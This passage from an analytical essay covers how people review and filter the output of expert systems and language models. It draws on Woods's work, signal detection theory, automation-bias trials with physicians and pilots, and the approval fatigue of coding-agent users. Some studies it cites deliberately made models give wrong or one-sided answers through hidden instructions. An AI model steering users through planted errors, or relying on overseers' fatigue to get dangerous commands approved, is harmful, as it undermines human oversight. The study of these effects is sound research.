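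The builders of an expert system mainly want a machine whose solutions are usually correct. Someone must also collect the data and act on the decision, and designers typically leave both to the user. Woods described this as using "the human as an interface between the machine and its environment". The user gathers data when prompted and then filters out bad solutions.

The machine therefore controls the interaction. The lawyer using the lease program may think it important that the heating failed all winter, but she cannot mention it unless a question allows for it. Woods cited earlier research in which such machine control harmed both users and overall performance. He also found a proposal to let physicians enter facts they considered important, even if the program did not use them, to make them more willing to adopt its solutions. This would have given them no influence over the result.

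Designers often treated a system's correctness and its acceptance by users as separate problems. If physicians did not adopt the solutions, designers tried to fix this outside the part of the system that produced them, such as by adding useful data-entry forms or standard reports. Woods argued that users very often reject solutions because of a deeper fault in how the person and the machine work together.

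It can also be unclear which solution the user is supposed to accept. Many systems listed possible diagnoses with a number for each. The user had to decide whether to act on the highest number, and what to do if several were high or none was. The most likely disease may also be less urgent than a rarer, more dangerous one. Woods added that the numbers usually supported only a ranking, although the display made the distances between them look meaningful. In INTERNIST-1, for example, a disease with 40 points is not twice as likely as one with 20.

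### The responsibility-authority double-bind

The user is responsible for the outcome and has the formal right to override the machine, but Woods doubted that she has the authority in practice. If she can only accept or reject the machine's solution, she may end up in what he called a responsibility-authority double-bind, where she must answer for the machine's decision but has little practical power to change it.

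Suppose the lease program advises against giving notice and the lawyer disagrees. If she overrides it and is wrong, she has to explain why she ignored an expert system. Woods expected that users for whom the consequences of such an error are too serious might never override the machine. Others might always reject its output and look for reasons to call it unreliable. In both cases the user has stopped judging each solution individually.

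People who refer a problem to a human specialist usually hand over both authority and responsibility, and the specialist becomes the main problem solver. When they consult a computer instead, it receives much of the effective authority, but the user remains responsible. According to Woods, researchers had already observed this double bind with simpler decision aids and automated industrial control.

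He quoted a 1984 account of circuit design in which the machine tells the engineer to keep out of the work and then leaves five wires unconnected. The engineer must connect them but doesn't know why the machine placed the other parts where it did, and so has to rethink the whole problem.

Filtering also requires the user to tell good solutions from bad ones and to keep enough skill to do so. Researchers model this judgment with two measures, sensitivity and response criterion. Woods wrote that very little was known about how well people filter another decision maker's solutions. Users might notice that an answer looks odd for its type of problem, or remember that the machine often fails in a certain situation. They could also solve the problem themselves and compare the answers, but then the user and the machine duplicate each other's work instead of contributing different knowledge.

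Explanations could help, but Woods had met commercial developers who were reluctant to provide them. A list of the rules behind each answer might help a competitor build a similar product. Some developers also feared that good explanations would make users skilled enough to leave and compete with the company.

### Judging the person and the machine together

Woods proposed treating the person and the machine as one "joint cognitive system" and measuring how well they perform together. The pair should do better than either could alone. Suppose a machine is right in 90 cases out of 100. The user corrects 4 of its 10 errors but replaces 6 of its correct answers with wrong ones, so together they are right in 88 cases. If the user had replaced only 1 correct answer, they would have been right in 93. The machine is equally accurate in both examples, so a test of the machine alone would not distinguish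 them.

He wanted designers to start by finding out what goes wrong in people's present work. If people tend to settle too early on one explanation, a good aid should make them consider more possibilities, and a machine that offers its own answer might make them consider fewer. He also wanted users to treat the machine's output as evidence for their own decision. This evidence quickly loses value if the machine is biased towards one answer, even when it detects problems well.

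Woods drew his evidence about good advice from Alty and Coombs's studies of people seeking help with a university's computers. In the unsatisfactory meetings, the adviser asked for specific facts and gave a solution with little explanation. The solution usually worked, but often for a narrower problem than the one the person had. In the better meetings, the adviser and the person seeking help defined the problem together. Woods concluded that a good adviser should be able to answer questions such as what would happen if the user tried something else, or what side effects a plan might have. He favoured machines that comment on the user's plan or display the problem in a way that helps the user think.

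His article reports no experiment of its own, and the evidence from Alty and Coombs concerns human advisers. The article is strongest as an account of what the consultation requires of its user.

### The Greek Oracle

Some of the builders of INTERNIST-1 came to a similar view. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) partly blamed the limited acceptance of diagnostic systems on the ambitious role that early developers had given them. In the "Greek Oracle" model, a physician turns to the program for advice, answers its questions, and otherwise defers to its style of dialogue and its recommendations. Shortliffe, who had developed MYCIN, agreed in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* (1991) that this wasted physicians' special skills of observation and gave them too little control. Woods had earlier cited Shortliffe for treating acceptance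 and correctness as separate issues, and had credited him with early work on a system that commented on physicians' plans.

Miller and Masarie responded with Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which kept INTERNIST-1's knowledge base but let the physician choose how to use it. She could ask which findings best confirm a suspected disease, or enter a few findings and see what might connect them. For one combination of fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell measure, QMR listed 135 ranked possibilities, with an infection of the heart lining first. She could also enter her own diagnosis and see which findings it explained, which expected findings were absent, and what to check next. Such requests took anywhere from seconds to a few minutes.

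Giving users more control did not bring these systems into everyday use. Van Ginneken observed in *Diagnostic Support* (1999) that no large diagnostic system was in widespread use in internal medicine, and still regarded poor integration with routine care as a major obstacle for QMR. Because physicians had to re-enter patient data by hand, it is hard to say how much of the earlier resistance came from the Greek Oracle model and how much from the data entry.

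Van Ginneken also described how filtering is difficult when a disease is missing from the list, because the physician cannot easily tell whether the program ruled it out or had no profile for it. A physician who already knows that the program covers the right area needs less help from it in finding that area.

### Thirty pilots and a poor route

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested how the timing of a computer's proposals affects the user. Thirty airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, had to decide whether to change an aircraft's route because of storms. Each pilot used one of three designs and worked through the same four cases.

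In the *sketching* design, pilots drew routes on a map, and the computer calculated details such as fuel and arrival times. The *on-request* design also let them set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask for the shortest route within those limits. The *automatic* design had both tools, and the computer also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one. These proposals were based on the assumption that the pilot wanted no turbulence or precipitation.

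| Design (10 pilots each) | Case 1: flew the computer's northern route | Case 2: flew north, the more efficient way | Case 3: flew the computer's poor eastern route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| On request | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Automatic | 9 | 10 | 4 |

(Sketching pilots never saw the computer's route, so those in the first and last columns had drawn the same one themselves.)

In the first case, everyone went north of the storm, but six of the sketching pilots stayed further away from it than the computer's route did. Drawing the route one leg at a time had made them look closely at a point where the shorter path passed near the forecast storm, and they began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the others looked at the finished route on a national map and thought it was fine. All the chosen routes were reasonable, so the computer's influence did no harm.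 In the second case, the computer's influence helped. Four sketching pilots went south, which used about 3 percent more fuel and took eight minutes longer, and three of the sketching pilots had not looked at the winds.

Layton and colleagues designed the third case so that the computer would perform badly. Because the program treated the forecast as certain, its eastern route from Cheyenne to San Antonio passed between two severe thunderstorms that could merge. The pilots knew forecasts can be wrong, but four of the ten in the automatic group took that route.

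Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group examined more than one general direction in detail, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the on-request group. Several pilots in the automatic group found the better western route but rejected it solely because they saw moderate turbulence near its end. They then fell back on the computer's route without considering how uncertain the weather around it was. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route. Because these pilots had not simply obeyed the computer, Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation.

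Smith, McCoy and colleagues report in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* that, in the same study, one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan (four pilots versus one). Layton and colleagues give no significance test for this difference, and an exact test shows that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 30 percent of the time. The evidence that the designs changed pilots' choices is much stronger in the first case, where chance would produce such differences less than 0.4 percent of the time. In the fourth case, which had fewer plausible routes, the choices hardly depended on the design.

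The results support Woods's concern that a machine's answer can narrow a person's search, but only in some situations. In the first case, four pilots in the sketching group worked out routes in both directions, and none of the twenty pilots in the other groups did. In the third case, however, the automatic group explored the most. The study is not entirely independent of Woods, who sat on Layton's dissertation committee.

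*Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) notes that designers often expect a person "in the loop" to catch a program's mistakes in situations the designers did not foresee. The pilots show that this safeguard can fail even when the person is experienced and working hard. Making people do more of the planning does not guarantee a good result either. One sketching pilot chose the poor eastern route without any suggestion, and another flew around the whole storm and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route needed. Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer could show the best route in each general direction, so that the pilot has to compare routes.

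*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who help plan and revise routes from the ground. The study examined when computer-generated plans help or harm dispatchers' planning, and how these plans change their thinking. The abstract reports no results, so it does not show whether dispatchers accepted the poor route as often as pilots did.

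### Systems that converse

A lawyer using a conversational language model can choose the first question, mention the broken heating without being asked, and ask what would happen if the client paid the service charge now. *A roadmap for medical large language models* (2026) describes similar uses in medicine, where models can read ordinary clinical notes and point out missing or conflicting information. These uses answer much of Woods's objection to machine control, reduce the user's work as a data gatherer, and allow the kind of discussion that Alty and Coombs found in good advisory meetings.

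Whether users take that control depends on how they work. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026) reports interviews with general practice trainees in Germany, who typically formed their own ideas about a diagnosis before asking a language model to check them. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Interviews cannot establish whether the trainees actually avoid being persuaded, and the medical roadmap warns that plausible suggestions may still influence clinical judgement. Their way of working resembles the pilots' on-request design. The lawyer's approval queue is closer to the automatic design, because the finished letter reaches her before she has thought about the case.

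The double-bind is less severe when the lawyer can ask the program to reconsider the paragraph on rent, because she can do more than accept or reject the letter. But she still has to know what to challenge, and she is still responsible for the result. If the program changes its answer whenever she objects, its agreement is weak evidence of who was right.

The lease program would have explained its answer by listing the rules it had used. Explanations are now easy to get, but a language model generates them as more text, which may not describe how it reached the answer. The lawyer can still check the clauses it mentions against the lease, but the explanation is less useful for finding omissions. Van Ginneken's problem has also become harder, because a language model has no list of profiles that she could search to see what it covers.

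Letting users converse with a system does not stop organizations from blaming them when they reject its solutions. A firm that counts how many machine-written drafts its lawyers accept, and treats each rejection as resistance to technology, makes the mistake Woods described.

His demand to measure the person and the machine together also still applies, and it becomes harder to satisfy as machines improve. If a program is right in 99 cases out of 100, a lawyer can correct at most one error. Even if she corrected it, wrongly overriding the program in two other cases would make the pair less accurate than the program alone.

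## How well people catch errors in work a machine produced

A lawyer who approves letters from a queue protects her clients only if she can tell which letters are faulty. Woods called such users "solution filters" and noted that even before an expert system reached its users, its builders depended heavily on specialists to notice and correct wrong output.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, looked at flight decks, power-plant control rooms and automated factories, where an automatic monitor raises an alert and a person then confirms or dismisses it. They treated both the monitor and the person as detectors under signal detection theory, which describes mathematically how well a detector can tell a signal from noise. The same theory fits a lawyer reviewing draft letters if we count the faulty letters as the signal.

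### Sensitivity and criterion

Each letter looks more or less wrong to the lawyer. Some sound letters look odd, and many faulty ones look fine. In the standard model, these impressions form two overlapping bell curves of the same width, one for sound letters and one for faulty letters, with the faulty curve further towards "looks wrong". The lawyer sets a threshold and rejects every letter beyond it.

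Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The response criterion is the position of the line, or how much evidence of a fault she needs before she rejects. Nobody can observe her impressions directly, but we can work out her sensitivity from what she rejects:

*d′* = *z*(share of faulty outputs rejected) − *z*(share of sound outputs rejected)

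The function *z* turns a share into a position on a bell curve. It gives 0 for 50 percent, about 1 for 84 percent and about −1 for 16 percent. A reviewer who rejects 84 percent of faulty letters and 16 percent of sound ones therefore has a sensitivity of about 2. A reviewer who rejects 30 percent of each has a sensitivity of 0, which is no better than chance.

The formula needs both shares because a reviewer can catch every fault by rejecting everything. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), they point out that a test rewards suspicion if it counts only the errors people catch. They therefore place true but surprising statements next to the errors and also count how often people wrongly change them. Overall accuracy has a similar weakness. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) explains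 that a judge's accuracy can change because the judge has become better at seeing the difference or more suspicious, and these call for opposite changes in design.

Sensitivity also depends on the cues available to the person checking the work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes whether the relevant cues are accessible and timely from whether the person can detect them. The lawyer can spot a wrong notice period by comparing the letter with the lease, but her sensitivity to an omission, such as the missing service charge, may be close to zero however carefully she reads.

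### Where to draw the line

The best criterion depends on how common faults are and how serious each kind of mistake is. Suppose a lawyer notices an unusual date in a letter. The evidence ratio is how many times more often such a date occurs in faulty letters than in sound ones. If it occurs in 8 percent of faulty letters and 2 percent of sound ones, the ratio is 4.

Let *p* be the share of letters that are faulty. Before she reads a letter, the odds that it is faulty are *p*/(1 − *p*), and multiplying these by the evidence ratio gives the odds after she has seen the date. With *p* at 5 percent, they are 4 × 5/95, or about 1 to 5. She should reject the letter if these odds, multiplied by the cost of accepting faulty work, exceed the cost of rejecting sound work. Rearranging gives the rule:

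evidence ratio > ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (cost of rejecting sound work / cost of accepting faulty work)

Peh and colleagues give a fuller version that also includes the benefits of correct decisions. In either version, the reviewer should require more evidence before reporting a fault when faults are rare, and less when missing one would do great harm.

### A better machine and a less watchful reviewer

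Suppose the program writes 1,000 letters and 5 percent are faulty. Suppose it later improves until only 1 percent are faulty, and the lawyer becomes more willing to accept its work.

| | Before the improvement | After the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty letters | 50 | 10 |
| Faulty letters she rejects | 30 (60%) | 3 (30%) |
| Sound letters she rejects | 95 (10%) | about 20 (2%) |
| Faulty letters that pass | 20 | 7 |
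| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Evidence ratio at which she rejects | 2.2 | 7.2 |

Clients are better off, since 7 faulty letters reach them instead of 20. The lawyer is also as good as before at telling sound letters from faulty ones. But she now catches only half the share of faults that she used to catch, because she needs more than three times as much evidence before she rejects a letter. (The evidence ratio in the last row is the height of the faulty curve divided by the height of the sound curve at her line.)

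Her shift can be reasonable. Suppose accepting a faulty letter is 9 times as bad as rejecting a sound one. Under the rule, the best threshold is then 19/9, or about 2.1, before the improvement and 99/9, or 11, afterwards. She has moved in the right direction, though she is still a little stricter than the best threshold.

We can check this by adding up the penalties for errors after the improvement, counting 1 for each sound letter rejected and 9 for each faulty letter accepted. With her old habits, she would have rejected 99 sound letters and accepted 4 faulty ones, for a total penalty of 135. Her new habits give a total of about 83. Approving everything unread would give 90, so her old strictness would now do more harm than no review, and her actual reviewing lowers the total by only about 7, not counting the time she spends on it.

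A criterion that suits ordinary faults can be too lax when one fault is much more serious. Suppose one of the ten is a wrong date that makes a client miss the only chance to leave the lease, a loss of 1,000 on the same scale. If it is no easier to spot than the others, she has a 30 percent chance of catching it with her new habits, compared with 60 percent with the old ones. Going back to the old habits would mean rejecting 79 more sound letters, a loss of 79, but would save 300 on average from this one fault.

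She is also unlikely to learn this from experience, because with her new habits she would catch such a fault about once in 3,300 letters. The faults she does catch are mostly minor, and the firm may never hear about some of those she misses, so her daily work gives her good reason to trust the program and little warning about the most serious error.

### What the alert should do

How readily a machine raises alerts also matters. Sorkin and Woods found that designers usually set an automatic monitor for the best balance of detections and false alarms on its own, but that this setting is not the best once a person has to follow up the alerts. Overall performance depended strongly on how the monitor's setting interacted with the person's way of monitoring, so they recommended adjusting the monitor to the person's workload.

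A law firm could meet the same problem if its program flagged doubtful letters. Suppose a sensitive setting flags 9 of the 10 faulty letters and 200 sound ones, but the lawyer has time to read only 100 of the 209. If she recognizes 60 percent of the faulty letters she reads, she will catch between two and three on average. A stricter setting flags only 7 of the faulty letters and 40 sound ones, but she can read all 47 and will catch about four.

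Sorkin and Woods also allowed the person's and the machine's errors to be partly correlated. If the same confusing clause misleads both the program and the lawyer, her review adds less protection than you would expect from her general skill. This matters for some of the experiments below, in which the machine's wrong answer was also the one people tend to give on their own.

### Automation bias before language models

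Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and neglect evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. They distinguish errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning. In one early study, every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine shut it down, although they had said in interviews that they would only reduce its power. People may therefore predict poorly how they will respond to a machine's advice.

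Researchers later found automation bias in medicine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They saw suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

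| Experience of the radiologists | Correct ratings, when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings, when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped radiologists a good deal, but wrong suggestions still led the most experienced group to misjudge more than a third of their cases. The radiologists were rating simulated advice in an experiment, so the figures do not measure how often this happens in a hospital. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made people less accurate than they were without any. According to the review, people also defer more when the advice is harder to verify.

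A recommendation can also affect reviewers in a way that ordinary performance figures don't show. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI that recommends an answer with AI that helps people examine hypotheses. The recommendations changed how much evidence people considered sufficient, and therefore which errors they made. People using the hypothesis-based AI required a similar amount of evidence to people working without AI.

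### Doctors with faulty advice from a chatbot

More recent trials use real language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, run from June to August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

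Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians who received unchanged advice averaged 84.9 percent, and those who received faulty advice averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with unchanged advice and 76.1 percent with faulty advice.

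These averages probably understate the effect of a faulty recommendation. The second group had sound advice in three of its six cases, so if the errors affected only the other three, the adjusted difference in those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 percent of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, and the rest were very unlikely to have been misled by it.

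It is less clear how much of the gap comes from automation bias, because no group worked without ChatGPT. Part of the difference may come from help the second group did not receive rather than harm from the errors, since a physician who spots a wrong recommendation and ignores it still has to find the diagnosis alone. The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians used the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Those who also saw an accuracy warning scored 7.6 points higher.

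### "Cognitive surrender"

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) included the comparison that the medical trial lacked. Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from strategically using a tool, such as a calculator, for part of a task, and consider it broader than automation bias because the person stops deliberating altogether.

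Participants solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could open a chat with GPT-4o next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. Participants could ignore the chat and always typed in their own final answer.

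In the first experiment, 121 people solved puzzles alone and 238 had access to a chat. People working alone got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. People with access to the chat got 71.0 percent right when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5 percent right when it was set to give the wrong one. They opened the chat on a little over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed right answers 92.7 percent of the time and wrong answers 79.8 percent of the time.

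The last figure overstates the chat's influence, because some people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is better evidence that the chat's wrong answers harmed performance. That average includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat, so the effect was probably larger when they did.

Access to the chat also raised people's average confidence to 77.0 percent, compared with 65.3 percent for people working alone, even though about half of the chat's answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

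In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. In their third, with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. We can apply the formula for sensitivity to all three experiments by treating an overridden answer as a rejected output. We calculated the last column from the reported averages, so it describes the group rather than any one person.

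| Condition (only puzzles where people opened the chat) | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0.62 |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 0.19 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 27.7% | 32.6% | −0.14 |
| Experiment 3, no payment or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.31 |
| Experiment 3, payment and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.22 |

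Most of these sensitivities are very low. Under time pressure, people rejected right answers slightly more often than wrong ones. However, Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the time limit changed how selective people were. Running out of time also counted as a wrong answer, which may explain part of the pattern.

Payment and feedback made the clearest difference. People rejected twice as many wrong answers and fewer right ones, so they got better at telling the two apart rather than just more suspicious. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so we cannot tell which mattered. Wrong answers still did harm even in this condition, where participants were right 64.2 percent of the time without the chat but only 45.5 percent of the time when the chat was wrong.

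The experiments measured people's answers, which don't show whether they stopped thinking. Someone who checks an explanation and finds it convincing gives the same answer as someone who copies it unread. The puzzles also made checking unusually difficult, because the chat's wrong answer matched many people's own first guess. This is an extreme case of the correlated errors in Sorkin and Woods's model. A lawyer who knows leases well might have more independent grounds for doubt.

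Participants may also have had sensible reasons for accepting so many answers. Nobody had told them that the chat would be wrong half the time, and people used to a mostly reliable ChatGPT would expect far fewer errors. The best rule was to reject an answer whenever the evidence pointed even slightly towards a fault, because half the answers were wrong and accepting a wrong one was about as bad as rejecting a right one. Shaw and Nave agree that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. Shaw told PsyPost, for *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that the experiments were "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of how people use AI in ordinary life.

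In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short reasoning test followed fewer. Trust mainly concerns how much evidence a person wants before rejecting an answer, while reasoning ability should affect whether they can see that it is wrong. The experiments did not separate these two effects.

### Programmers and the code they accept

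Programmers can run a machine's output to see whether it works, a check that lawyers don't have. But code can run correctly and still be insecure. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes an earlier user study in which people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

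In a more recent survey of developers, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25 percent of respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Almost all respondents (99.1 percent) had at least once accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, and 78.5 percent said this had happened more than once or twice.

These figures are less alarming than they sound, because a developer who has accepted thousands of pieces of AI-generated code has probably let a bug through at some point, as has almost anyone who reviews colleagues' code. The correlations between answers are more informative. Developers who read more carefully reported fewer such bugs (a correlation of −0.53 among 116 people), and those who accepted code because it "looks right" reported more (0.66). More experienced developers said they read somewhat more carefully. All of this is self-reported,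 so careful readers may also think better of their results.

### People also reject good advice

In most experiments so far, researchers plant errors and count how many people accept them. This is a good way to detect too much trust in the machine, but a poor way to detect too little. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets that covered both mistakes, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during a colonoscopy, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The AI was right in 77 percent of cases.

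People and AI disagreed in about a third of cases. In 21 percent of all cases, the AI was right and the person was wrong, and people switched to the AI's answer in only 34 percent of these. In another 13 percent, the AI was wrong and the person was right, and people kept their own answer in 80 percent of these. People therefore got about 14 percent of all cases wrong by rejecting good advice and less than 3 percent wrong by accepting bad advice.

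Berger and colleagues also used signal detection theory, but they counted following correct advice as a hit and following incorrect advice as a false alarm. Their pooled figures give a sensitivity of about 0.43, as poor as in most of Shaw and Nave's conditions. The criterion was on the opposite side from Shaw and Nave's, meaning that participants were reluctant to accept the machine's answer. Explanations from the AI did not consistently improve either measure.

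People can lose accuracy by accepting too little of an AI's advice or by failing to tell good advice from bad, and how much each problem mattered varied by task. In one study, people telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones were right 51 percent of the time by themselves, hardly better than guessing. The AI was right 87 percent of the time, so they could have done much better just by accepting more of its advice. In a study of book reviews, people and AI were both right more than 80 percent of the time, and only a large improvement in telling good advice from bad would have helped much.

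Whether people answer before seeing the AI's answer may explain much of the difference between these results and cognitive surrender. In the deepfake and rearrest studies, people answered first and then had to change their minds to follow the AI. Shaw and Nave's participants could open the chat before settling on an answer. The lawyer with an approval queue is closer to their situation. If she had already drafted her own letter, she might keep it even if the AI's was better.

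Both sets of results show that people often cannot tell good machine output from bad. Automation bias occurs when someone who has this difficulty tends to accept the output. The same person may tend to reject it in a different task, so a firm that warns its lawyers not to trust the program may lead them to reject more of its output without getting better at spotting errors.

### Approval fatigue

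People find it harder to keep reviewing carefully when requests arrive constantly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97 percent of the prompts that asked permission for a single action, but rejected 39 percent of the plans it showed them. In a separate study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

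The 97 percent approval rate is weak evidence that users are careless. Most prompts probably concern harmless, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 percent of all commands. The contrast with plans is also hard to interpret, because a user may reject a safe plan that doesn't do what she wanted.

The planted command avoids this objection because everyone who approved it made a mistake. A company can also count its users' rejections, but it does not know how many dangerous commands they approved unless it planted those commands itself. However, the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly, since it published the results while moving its users away from manual approval. Still, a long session with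 one dangerous command is closer to real work than a trial in which half the advice is wrong.

Planted errors can also show what kind of decline has occurred, as long as someone counts the sound work that people reject. The lawyer who once rejected 60 percent of faulty letters and 10 percent of sound ones had a sensitivity of 1.53. If she gets tired, reads only every second letter and approves the rest, she will reject 30 percent of the faulty letters and 5 percent of the sound ones, and her overall sensitivity will fall to 1.12. If she instead reads every letter but demands more evidence before rejecting one, she may reject the same 30 percent of faulty letters but only 2 percent of the sound ones, and her sensitivity will still be 1.53.

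A lawyer who stops checking half of her letters can miss as many faults as one who changes her standard for rejecting them. Anthropic does not report how often its testers refused harmless commands at each stage of a session, so the fall from 17 to 5 percent could reflect either change. A firm that tests its own reviewers needs enough planted errors to distinguish the two. If it plants only three, a lawyer who catches them all has a rejection rate of 100 percent, for which *z* is infinite. Peh and colleagues deal with this by adding half an error to the number caught and one to the total, which gives 3.5 out of 4, and by combining the results of several tests.

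## How a machine's draft shapes what people write and think

Sensitivity and criterion describe how a reviewer judges a text. A draft can also affect her before she judges anything. If the lawyer finds a draft letter about notice periods in her queue, she starts thinking about notice periods, and the letter she sends will probably stay close to the draft. Psychologists call this influence of a starting point "anchoring".

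A machine's draft can change the wording of a lawyer's letter, such as how firmly she states that her client can leave. It can change the content, for example by omitting the service charge. It can also change the lawyer's belief, so that she comes to think the charge doesn't count as rent. Researchers often call all of these effects "influence", but one can occur without the others. A lawyer in a hurry may send advice that differs from what she would have written herself and still hold the same view of the lease.

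### Before the writer chooses

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people to write a short opinion on whether social media is good for society. Whenever a writer paused for about two seconds, a program based on the language model GPT-3 suggested a continuation, with hidden instructions to favour one side. Immediately afterwards, an interviewer replayed the session and asked what the writer had been thinking as each suggestion appeared.

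People normally use pauses in their writing to plan the next sentence. One participant, a trained writer, described reading the machine's suggestions instead: "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Writers began deciding whether they agreed with the suggestions instead of working out their own views, and several found this easier. Many accepted sentences they would not have written themselves, because they saw nothing wrong with them. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but ended up writing about fake news and harassment because the critical suggestions "weren't wrong".

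Accepting such a sentence can be reasonable for the writer and still make the text worse. Suppose, for illustration, that the lawyer's own sentence would be worth 10 points to the client and take 4 points of effort to write, while the suggested one is worth 8 and takes 1 to read. If she subtracts effort from value, the suggestion scores 7 and her own sentence 6, but accepting the suggestion gives the client the weaker sentence. She also has to guess the value of her own sentence, because she hasn't written it.

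Participants in Bhat and colleagues' study often edited the suggestions they had accepted, shortening them or adding examples from their own lives, but they usually kept the ideas. They felt in control because they could delete anything, although they could not choose which ideas the program showed them.

### Single words and reply buttons

A phone keyboard that suggests the next word makes common words quicker to enter than unusual ones. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos studied the effect in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (2020). According to Bhat and colleagues' summary, suggestions led to more predictable language and shorter sentences. An earlier study by the same three researchers found that positively slanted suggestions made people's writing more positive.

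Reply buttons offer a complete answer to a message. Wenker (2023), in *Who Wrote this?*, tested them in July 2022 with 346 employees of two German companies. Each person answered twelve emails, adapted from a sales director's inbox, by choosing one of the suggested replies or writing a new one. One group saw replies written by employees. The other two saw replies generated by AI, and one of these two had only a few seconds per email. Software rated the tone of each reply from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive).

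| Suggested replies | Tone of the suggestions | Tone of the answers | Answers that used a suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by employees | 0.36 | 0.47 | 92.1% |
| Generated by AI | 0.55 | 0.58 | 87.4% |
| Generated by AI, with a time limit | 0.55 | 0.64 | 83.0% |

People who saw more positive suggestions gave more positive answers. Wenker attributes this to priming, in which the suggestions unconsciously affect what people consider appropriate. A simpler possible explanation is that most answers were suggestions people had clicked, so the answers would be more positive even if nobody's thinking had changed. Tone also doesn't show whether anyone agreed to something they would otherwise have refused. The study is therefore good evidence that suggestions change wording, but weaker evidence that they change content.

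For an email that asked two questions, 46 percent of people with a time limit wrote their own reply instead of accepting a suggested one, compared with about 30 percent of those without a limit. Wenker suggests that people in a hurry stop considering suggestions that fit badly and type an answer themselves.

The designers of a reply menu can also widen the choice. Wenker describes how Google's Smart Reply adds a negative answer if its three best suggestions include a positive one but no negative one. Without such a rule, users could accept with one tap but would have to type a refusal.

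### Sentence completions

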